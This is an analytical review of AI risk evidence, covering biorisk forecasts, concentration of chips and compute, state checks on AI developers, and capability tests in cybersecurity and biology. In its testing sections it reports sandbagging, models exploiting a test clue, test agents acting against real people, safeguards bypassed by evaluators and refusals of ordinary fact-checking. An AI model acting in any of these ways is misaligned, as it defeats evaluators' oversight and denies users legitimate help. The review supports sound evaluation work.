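| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving problems with experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with the safeguards below | 0.4% |

The safeguards were protections against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic genetic material screen customers and orders. An increase from 0.3% to 1.5% would mean at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

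The conditional answers are useful because they show which developments experts think would matter and what might counteract them. The exact numbers deserve less trust. The median expert gave a slightly lower figure for helping half of all non-experts to make a virus than for doing well on a test about experiments, even though the former seems much closer to an attack.

OpenAI's o3 model had already met one of the conditions by April 2025, when its score on the test matched that of the top virologists. Most participants had expected this to happen after 2030. If experts believed their own conditional forecasts, they should then have raised their estimates to about 1.5%. When the institute later asked a different group a slightly broader question about 2028, the median estimate was still 0.3%. Some of that group may not have known about the o3 result, or may have thought the test less important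 than the earlier experts had.

The 46 experts may also be unrepresentative. A forum post, *We don't know how concerned experts are*, points out that the researchers invited about 1,500 people, so only 3% completed the survey. The invitations said it could take 5 to 15 hours, which would discourage people who were busy or thought the subject unimportant.

### Predicting a laboratory trial

The later group also made predictions that researchers could check within months. The nonprofit Active Site was running a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks, with and without AI. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares their median predictions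 with the outcome.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Prediction of the whole group | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters came closest, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. With groups this small, the differences were not statistically significant, but the order stayed the same in more than 75% of the simulated samples that Parry and colleagues drew from the data.

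Superforecasters were more accurate mainly because they better predicted how badly novices would do in general. Judging by the medians, they expected AI to raise novices' success rate by about 8 percentage points, compared with about 10 for virologists, and the trial found no significant effect. For superforecasters, that meant a doubling of the success rate, while for virologists it meant an increase of only a third. This comparison is rough because subtracting one median from another does not give the median forecast of uplift. Still, it is weak evidence that superforecasters understand AI's effects better than virologists do.

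Three months later, 65 of the 77 participants answered again after seeing the trial's results. The group's estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results best, the median estimate fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

These changes were modest, even though the result surprised most participants. That seems reasonable, since the trial tested mid-2025 AI on only part of what an attack would require, and the forecasts were for 2028. If a future trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it, participants' median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%.

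### Which forecasts can be checked

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Testing this takes many predictions with known outcomes, so one laboratory trial is not enough. The largest relevant check so far, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament, on subjects including AI, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. Superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate overall. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individuals' forecasts, which did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change.

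Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI went on to make on four benchmarks, and experts had given 24.6%. In July 2025, an AI system achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. In the laboratory trial, forecasters instead expected too much of AI. People may underestimate how quickly AI's abilities improve but overestimate how quickly those abilities help a beginner with practical work, which would explain both errors.

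Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk, so these results don't show whose estimates of catastrophe to believe. Waiting for 2028 won't settle the question of epidemics either. In the survey that accompanied the trial, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, and a year without an epidemic would be almost equally likely at either end of that range. Researchers can check forecasts of the steps leading to an attack with weapons of mass destruction, but they can rarely check forecasts of the attack itself.

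Forecasts of cybercrime losses are much easier to check, because the FBI publishes reported losses every year. For 2031, the median expert in the 2026 survey expected reported losses of $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Researchers could also test forecasts of individual steps in an attack. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered specialists the most valid source of such estimates but noted that there are few of them. They left open whether superforecasters could usefully estimate how much a model's abilities would help with a particular step.

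Forecasts about power concentration are the hardest of the three to check, but the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts one measurable question about it. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that at least two more will join them by 2040. Without that assumption, the median forecast is that the number will stay about the same. Even a correct forecast would settle only part of the argument about power, because a country can become authoritarian for reasons unrelated to AI, and a company can gain enormous influence over a country that still holds fair elections.

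## Measurements of who controls AI and how states compete for it

Most forecasts about AI and political power are hard to check, but researchers can measure who makes the chips, who owns the computing power and how far ahead the leading models are. A few companies dominate the supply of chips, while competition among model developers is much stronger. The best evidence that AI helps a government stay in power comes from China, and it concerns facial recognition, not general-purpose models.

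### One index for the whole supply chain

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share of a market. If three companies have 50%, 30% and 20%, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of 100 equal-sized companies scores 100. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which is about 2.6 in this example. US competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

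Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to each layer of the AI supply chain for which market shares were available in July 2026.

| Layer | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading models | 19%, one company | About 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63%, three companies | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74%, three companies | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57%, one company | 4,174 |
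| Advanced chip packaging | 90%, TSMC | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | 99%, China | 9,804 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | 100%, ASML | About 10,000 |

Packaging joins processors and memory into a working AI chip, lithography machines print the circuits, and gallium is a metal used in some chips. Concentration is lowest among the models, which get most of the attention from regulators, and rises sharply further up the supply chain, toward the raw materials.

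For AI chips, Akimitsu gives only the leading supplier's share, 86%, which alone would put the index at 7,396 or more. But Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute that publishes an annual AI Index, attributes just over 60% of the world's AI computing power to Nvidia, and that share alone would contribute only about 3,600. The two shares probably differ because Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so these chips add to the world's computing power but barely appear in sales figures.

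An upstream supplier can put the most pressure on buyers by refusing to sell. If gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost, a tenfold rise in its price would raise the chip's cost by only 0.9%, but a factory that can't get any gallium may have to stop production. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the US in 2024.

The low score for models is less reliable than the others. It is based on data from OpenRouter, which passes software developers' requests to many competing models. The data exclude people who use ChatGPT directly, and developers who choose OpenRouter probably switch between models more than most customers do. Akimitsu also reports an index of about 490 based on how many leading models each AI developer released in 2025, but that method gives a model with hardly any users as much weight as ChatGPT.

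Sorting the same models by country gives a very different result. The index rises from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026 because almost all leading models now come from the US or China, though the 2026 figure covers only 23 models. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 leading models and American ones released 68, which implies an index of just over 4,000.

### Who owns and who uses the computing power

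Cloud revenue is only a rough guide to who has the chips needed for AI, so Epoch AI estimates chip holdings from company accounts, analysts' figures and data on large data centres. It counts each chip as a number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, based on how many calculations the chip can do per second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Google alone held about 25%.

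These figures point towards growing concentration, but owners rent out many of their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much hardware five leading developers were using in December 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate, in H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
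| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Whether this counts as highly concentrated depends on how the market is defined. If these five developers were the whole market, the index would be about 2,220, well above the US threshold. But Epoch AI roughly estimates that 16 million H100 equivalents were running worldwide, and measured against that total, the five developers contribute only about 330 points. The lower figure is more relevant to who can run AI at all, and the higher one to who can train the most advanced models, though the higher one is somewhat too high because it leaves out every other developer.

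The developers' share of AI computing power will probably grow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. This is only an illustration, and the chip industry might not be able to keep up. In November 2026, Anthropic's spending on computing was still growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

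The cost makes it hard for a new company to catch up. Epoch AI expected worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to raise about $117 billion after fees when it sold shares to the public in November. Google bought about $10 billion of those shares and the chip company Broadcom about $1 billion, and both also supply Anthropic with computing power or equipment. The HHI doesn't reflect these ties because it counts Google and Anthropic as entirely separate competitors.

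Estimates of national shares vary with what researchers count.

| What Epoch AI counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Where AI chips have ended up since 2022, based on customs records | 72% | About 10% |
| Who owned the leading AI chips at the end of 2025 | Over 70% for five companies alone | Just over 5% |
| Performance of large chip clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |

The ownership estimate leaves out chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts these at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median would raise China's share to 8% or 9%, close to the customs-based figure. China's share of clusters is also uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because little is known about the country's data centres. But the US leads by at least five to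 one in every estimate.

Private AI investment in the US is 23 times as high as in China, according to Stanford's AI Index as reported by The Next Web (2026). This ratio exaggerates the difference in total spending because it leaves out money from the Chinese state.

### How far ahead the best models are

Owning most of the chips gives a company less control if anyone can download a model almost as good as its own. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows the best downloadable models about three months behind the leading closed ones in October 2025. Epoch AI measured an average gap of four months between January and May 2026. In October 2026, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. These short delays are the best evidence against the idea that a few companies already control advanced AI, although running a model at scale still takes many chips.

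Estimates of how far Chinese models trail the frontier depend heavily on the tests used. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, judged that the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only about two months. On a well-known science test, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The private test is probably better evidence, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests, sometimes without meaning to. CAISI is part of a government that wants to be ahead, which could bias its judgement, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

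In July 2026, CAISI (2026) found that another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. That month, Moonshot's Kimi K3 also overtook Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a ranking based on which models' answers people prefer. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this as a sign that the gap had closed much faster than expected. The headline overstates China's progress, since Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.8 with a better model in June, and people's preferences are a poor test of how well models do difficult work such as finding software flaws.

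The AI Index has a similar problem. In March 2026 it found the best American model 39 points ahead of the best Chinese one in the same kind of ranking, a lead that The Next Web describes as less than three percentage points. That figure seems to come from dividing 39 by the models' scores of about 1,500. The result means little because the scores have no natural zero. On the usual scale for such rankings, a 39-point lead means people would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time.

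Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. China has perhaps a tenth of the computing power, but its models are usually less than a year behind.

### From market share to political power

A company can dominate a market without having much influence over how people live. ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines, but it needs the Dutch government's permission to export them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) suggests four conditions under which a company's market power becomes a danger to people's rights. The service must be important to economic or social life, the provider must be difficult to replace, its decisions must be opaque, and the people affected must have no effective way to challenge them. Market shares help assess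 only the second condition. A small company that supplied the only system for deciding disability benefits could meet all four.

Studies of repression measure political effects more directly. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports, with records of almost three million government contracts. Local governments bought more facial recognition in the quarter after an episode of unrest.

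It is harder to tell whether facial recognition reduced later protests, because officials may buy it where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison could then make it look useless or even harmful to the government. Beraja and colleagues addressed this by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but is outside officials' control. Weather that usually encourages protest had less effect in places that had invested more in facial recognition. The companies that won government contracts produced about 49% more software in the two years afterwards than before.

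This is fairly strong evidence that specialised AI helped an existing government suppress protest, but weaker evidence of how much AI contributed, since local governments bought cameras at the same time and may have changed their policing in other ways. News reports are also an imperfect record of unrest in a country with heavy censorship.

An earlier study by Xu Xu, *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), bears more directly on the argument that rulers who depend less on their citizens will do less for them. As Chinese counties adopted a digital police surveillance system, they arrested more political activists and spent less on public goods. This is what the argument predicts, although much of that system used older technology than today's AI.

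Beraja and colleagues later studied the international trade in surveillance AI. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import it from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. AI imports from the US did not follow the same pattern. The study doesn't show that these governments would have been weaker without the technology.

There is much less evidence about general-purpose models. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked Chinese and foreign models 145 political questions, and the Chinese models refused to answer far more often. A government can therefore influence what a general-purpose model tells people, but the study did not measure whether the refusals changed people's beliefs or made them less likely to protest. Such models might also make surveillance cheaper by reading millions of messages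 that no police force has the staff to read.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public is unusually clear about who controls a leading developer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the company has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one of them. Two other groups hold most of the power:

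- Seven co-founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, jointly control a company called Founder LLC. It owns a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, as Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, describes.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock.

The founders lose their majority if fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

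The founders' votes also show how a concentration index can understate power. If the founders voted together and thousands of small shareholders held the other 49.9%, the HHI for votes would be about 2,510, roughly the same as if four people each held a quarter. Yet the founders would win every decision that needed a simple majority. A company with half of a market, by contrast, still has to compete for customers.

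Anthropic's founders hold private power, and the trust that checks it is also private. The founders cannot choose most of the directors, and the trust cannot outvote the founders on other matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that this structure could protect long-term research from investors who want faster returns. It could also keep a serious mistake from being corrected, because outside shareholders could do little if the founders and the trust agreed. Before the filing, the trustees chose their own successors under an agreement that was not public, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That made it hard for outsiders to judge how independent the trust would be in a dispute.

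The filing contains little information about Anthropic's power over anyone else. Seven people control the company, which uses perhaps 7% of the world's AI computing power. Its customers can switch to a competitor, and it has to obey the law.

### The withdrawal of two models

The US government had demonstrated the last of these limits a few months earlier, on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had described government access to new models before release as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing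 system in practice.

In this case, the state quickly checked private power. This is evidence against the idea that the US government already depends too much on AI companies to restrain them, at least when the companies have competitors. If Anthropic had been the only supplier of a system essential to hospitals and the army, even 19 days without its best models might have been too harmful.

The episode is less reassuring about oversight of the government itself. The administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework in November, so outsiders could not judge whether it treated companies consistently. A government with this power could stop the release of a dangerous model, but it could also punish a company it disliked or keep the best models for its own agencies.

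A separate dispute shows that courts can impose some limits on the state's power over AI companies. The Department of War, as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 August a federal court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). The ruling did not establish a general right for companies to release any model they like.

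### Chips, armies and safety tests

Export controls are also the main US tool for slowing China's AI development. The US government has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which belongs to SpaceX.

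Enforcement is far from perfect. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI thinks the gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, although customs records can also differ for innocent reasons.

The controls have probably limited the amount of AI China can run more than the quality of its best models. Six leading Chinese AI companies together earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and a shortage of chips to serve customers may be one reason. Their models have still stayed within about a year of the frontier. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, so the seven-month gap could mean either that they failed or that they kept China from catching up.

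Military budgets are harder to compare because China publishes no breakdown comparable to the Pentagon's. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomy, most of it for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Its best-known contracts for general-purpose models were much smaller. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which together would equal about 6% of the autonomy request if spent in full. That December it made Google's Gemini available to about three million military and civilian staff, which shows how quickly a military can give its staff access to a model, but not how much they rely on it. These figures show that the US is investing heavily, but not which country is ahead or whether one is reacting to the other.

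Race theories' most important prediction is that competition makes developers less careful, and the evidence for it is thin. Cristina Criddle reported in the *Financial Times* in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate some new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. These explanations could both be true. Shorter tests are not necessarily worse, but some dangerous abilities take testers a long time to find.

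OpenAI's safety policy from the same month is clearer evidence that competition can affect standards. It allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and judges that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The policy shows that OpenAI planned for competitive pressure, but does not show that the company has relaxed its requirements.

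These examples are about companies. The evidence that rivalry between governments has shortened safety tests is even weaker, and in June 2026 the US government kept two of the best American models off the market for 19 days despite its competition with China.

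## Tests of what models can do with cyberattacks and weapons knowledge

Researchers can directly test what someone could do with a model in cyberattacks and with some weapons, for which market shares and chip counts are poor guides. In less than three years, the best models have gone from failing most beginners' cybersecurity exercises to breaking into a well-secured practice network. They also outscore experts on hard questions about laboratory work in biology, but it is much less clear how much this would help anyone make a weapon.

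### How a capability test works

A common cybersecurity test is "capture the flag", in which a model must find a short piece of text hidden in a practice system. Scoring is easy because the model either produces the text or doesn't. Open-ended questions about biology or chemistry are harder to score. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested more than 30 advanced models, uses other AI models to grade many of these answers, although these graders can make mistakes.

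A model may succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so the institute usually gives it ten attempts. Ten attempts still leave the true success rate uncertain. If a model succeeds in six, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%.

Interpreting these scores also requires a human baseline. On the institute's open-ended biology questions, people with PhDs or similar experience averaged 38% of the available marks. The best models scored up to about 61%, which is 60% higher in relative terms.

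The main danger in these tests is underestimating what a model can do. Models perform much better with the right scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and helps it split a job into steps. The institute spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one model and raised the model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. A tight limit on how much text the model can process also lowers its score.

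Models may also refuse to answer. The biosecurity researcher Stephen Turner asked a group of Claude agents, and then other models, to fact-check his review of this field, but nearly all of them refused (Turner, 2026, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*). Testers therefore often switch off a model's safeguards or leave refused questions out of the score. The result shows what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had got past the safeguards of every system it had tested, although this took its experts ten minutes for one system and more than seven hours for another.

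A model could underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The institute had not caught any model doing this unprompted. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, found that Astra could sandbag without being detected when testers told it to.

Other flaws in the tests make scores too high. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, but it may have seen some of the vulnerabilities in training. In one task it failed to exploit the vulnerability it was given and used a different one from memory. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from vulnerabilities that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, so memory explains only part of its ability.

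### From beginners' exercises to a hardened network

In early 2024, the best models completed just over 10% of the institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks, which are meant for people with less than a year's experience. By late 2025, the best models completed 50%. That year the institute also tested the first model that could complete any of its expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years' experience.

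The AI Security Institute also estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which the institute published in May 2026, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% success rate on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Starting from 16 minutes, the length would reach about 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and about an hour and a half at the faster one.

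The tasks soon became too easy to measure what newer models could do. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The doubling times are also rough, because the institute had timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest.

A real cyberattack requires many steps in the right order. To test whether a model can carry them out, the institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model must work through without human help.

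| Results published | Range | Defences | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | A network with nine goals, of which the institute reported the first three | Not described | Models increasingly reached the easiest goal but rarely the other two |
| May 2026 | "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company | None, and the model starts with access to the network | Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
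| May 2026 | "Cooling Tower" | None, and the model starts with access to the network | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | "Zero Energy" | Strong security controls, but no security team | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 each made only ten attempts at "The Last Ones", so the difference between their results could easily be luck. But luck can't easily explain the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released only eight weeks apart.

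The AI Security Institute meant its Zero Energy cyber range to last as a test of models. It spent five months on the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute explains in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but this one had no deliberately planted route. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models made and repaired their own tools during the test, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

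Twelve successes in twelve attempts would be very unlikely if the true success rate under the same conditions were much below 75%. But those conditions made the task easier. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. No security team was watching, whereas in a real company someone might notice an intruder at work for 15 hours and cut off its access.

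Active defenders are the most important thing missing from these tests. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends including them, because every good model is close to getting full marks on simple exercises. The institute said in May that it was developing ranges with active defences.

More realistic tests can also be more dangerous to run. The AI Security Institute had given some agents internet access, as a real attacker would have, and a few of them acted against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with tighter limits on internet access (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

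### Attacks on real software

Simulated networks may be easier to attack than the products people rely on. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware with a benchmark called FrontierCyber. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Some of GPT-6 Astra's attacks used zero-days, flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* mentions one in a widely used database system.

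However, Astra did not beat any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Criminals may not need to beat such targets, since many hospitals and small companies run software with much weaker protection. The result is more reassuring for well-defended systems, such as the best-protected parts of a power grid.

These cyber abilities also spread to open-weight models. The AI Security Institute found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that delay holds, anyone will be able to download a model with GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities between January and April 2027. Its users could cheaply remove any refusals its developer had trained into it.

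### Knowledge of biology

The best-known public test of dangerous biological knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Its questions cover how to fix problems in laboratory work with viruses and exclude explicitly hazardous material. Answers must match the correct one exactly, which helps explain why human experts score only about 22%. OpenAI's o3 had matched top virologists on the test by April 2025.

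Newer models have scored well above that level. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%. GPT-6 Astra had scored 57.8%. Both models did about as well on an updated test that makes it harder to guess answers from the wording, so such guessing probably doesn't explain their scores.

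The best models are not far ahead of the rest. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52% in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), level with Beam. Different teams ran these tests, and SecureBio excluded questions that a model refused, so small differences mean little. On a related test about human pathogens, all 13 models in the Beam comparison beat the experts' 31%. Only one percentage point separated the top five, so the test can no longer show which of the leading models knows most.

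SecureBio found no sudden jump in biological ability between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model did slightly better on virology but worse on molecular biology and on a set of highly specialised questions. In cybersecurity, by contrast, models went from failing Zero Energy every time to solving it every time in a single generation.

Answering questions is also easier than completing a whole piece of work. The AI Security Institute tested whether models could design plasmids, small circles of DNA that biologists routinely use in genetic engineering. The models could find the parts in online databases but struggled to produce a complete design. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) cited this finding in October 2026, but it dates from December 2025 and covers models released up to October 2025. Newer models may well do better.

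OpenAI has tried to measure more advanced skills, with mixed success. In one test, a model had to work out which of five protein designs would bind to a target. A score of 30% would have suggested a dangerous level of skill, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0%. Picking one design at random would have been right 20% of the time, so Astra's score may partly reflect how OpenAI set up the test. Some earlier versions of the model had also found a clue to the number of correct designs in the name of a setting. OpenAI has retired the test. Astra also fell short of the threshold on a newer test about how viruses that infect bacteria evolve.

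### Toxic molecules on a computer

The most famous test in chemistry, described in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022), used a model that normally helped a small company look for medicines, not a general-purpose model. For a conference on the misuse of science, the researchers had it look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000, including known nerve agents and others that seemed to be new.

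Nobody made any of these molecules. The model only predicted that they would be toxic, and some predictions were probably wrong. Anyone who wanted to use one as a weapon would also have to work out how to make it, obtain ingredients that may be legally controlled, produce enough of it and spread it. The study is good evidence that software can quickly generate ideas for chemical weapons, but a lack of ideas was probably never the main obstacle, since several deadly agents have been known for decades.

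Later tests of general-purpose models have focused on practical knowledge. In the AI Security Institute's chemistry tests, people with PhDs or similar experience averaged 48% on open-ended questions and 38% on questions about failed experiments. Models outperformed the experts in biology first, and by late 2025 their results in chemistry were catching up quickly. There is less public evidence on chemistry than on biology, partly because developers often report the two together, as OpenAI does by giving each model a single rating for biological and chemical risks.

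### Why so little is public about nuclear weapons

Hardly any public test scores cover nuclear or radiological weapons. Much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so most researchers could not legally write the hardest questions or check the answers. Publishing a list of what a model got right might also help someone tell good information from bad. Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, whose staff can legally handle such information, but outsiders cannot see how well the models did.

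Knowledge may also matter less for nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is extremely difficult to make without a large industrial programme. This is a good reason to expect models to help a small group less with nuclear weapons than with biological ones. The argument is weaker for a government that already has such a programme, and for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material by simpler means.

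### When developers decide a model is dangerous

OpenAI's policy has a Critical threshold above its High one. A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

| Date | Model | Decision | Main reason |
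|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry | Precaution, without definitive evidence |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | High in biology and chemistry | The same precaution |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | High in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but not Critical | It could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, before release | Possibly Critical in cybersecurity | OpenAI could not rule it out |
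| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Tests and attacks supervised by experts |

In three of these five decisions, OpenAI acted because it could not show that a model was below the threshold. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help novices, and it treated GPT-5 the same way. Anthropic gave a similar reason in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against CBRN weapons.

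This kind of precautionary rating is sensible, but it is not a finding that the model is dangerous, because it can reflect the limits of the tests as much as the model's abilities. A developer can rule out a serious risk when its model fails easy tests. Once the model passes them, the developer needs harder tests that a weak model would fail, and few of those exist in biology.

On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI believed that the model had reached it. The most important new evidence came from attacks on a widely used browser and an operating system. Experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that lacked some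 of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to break into the official release. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours.

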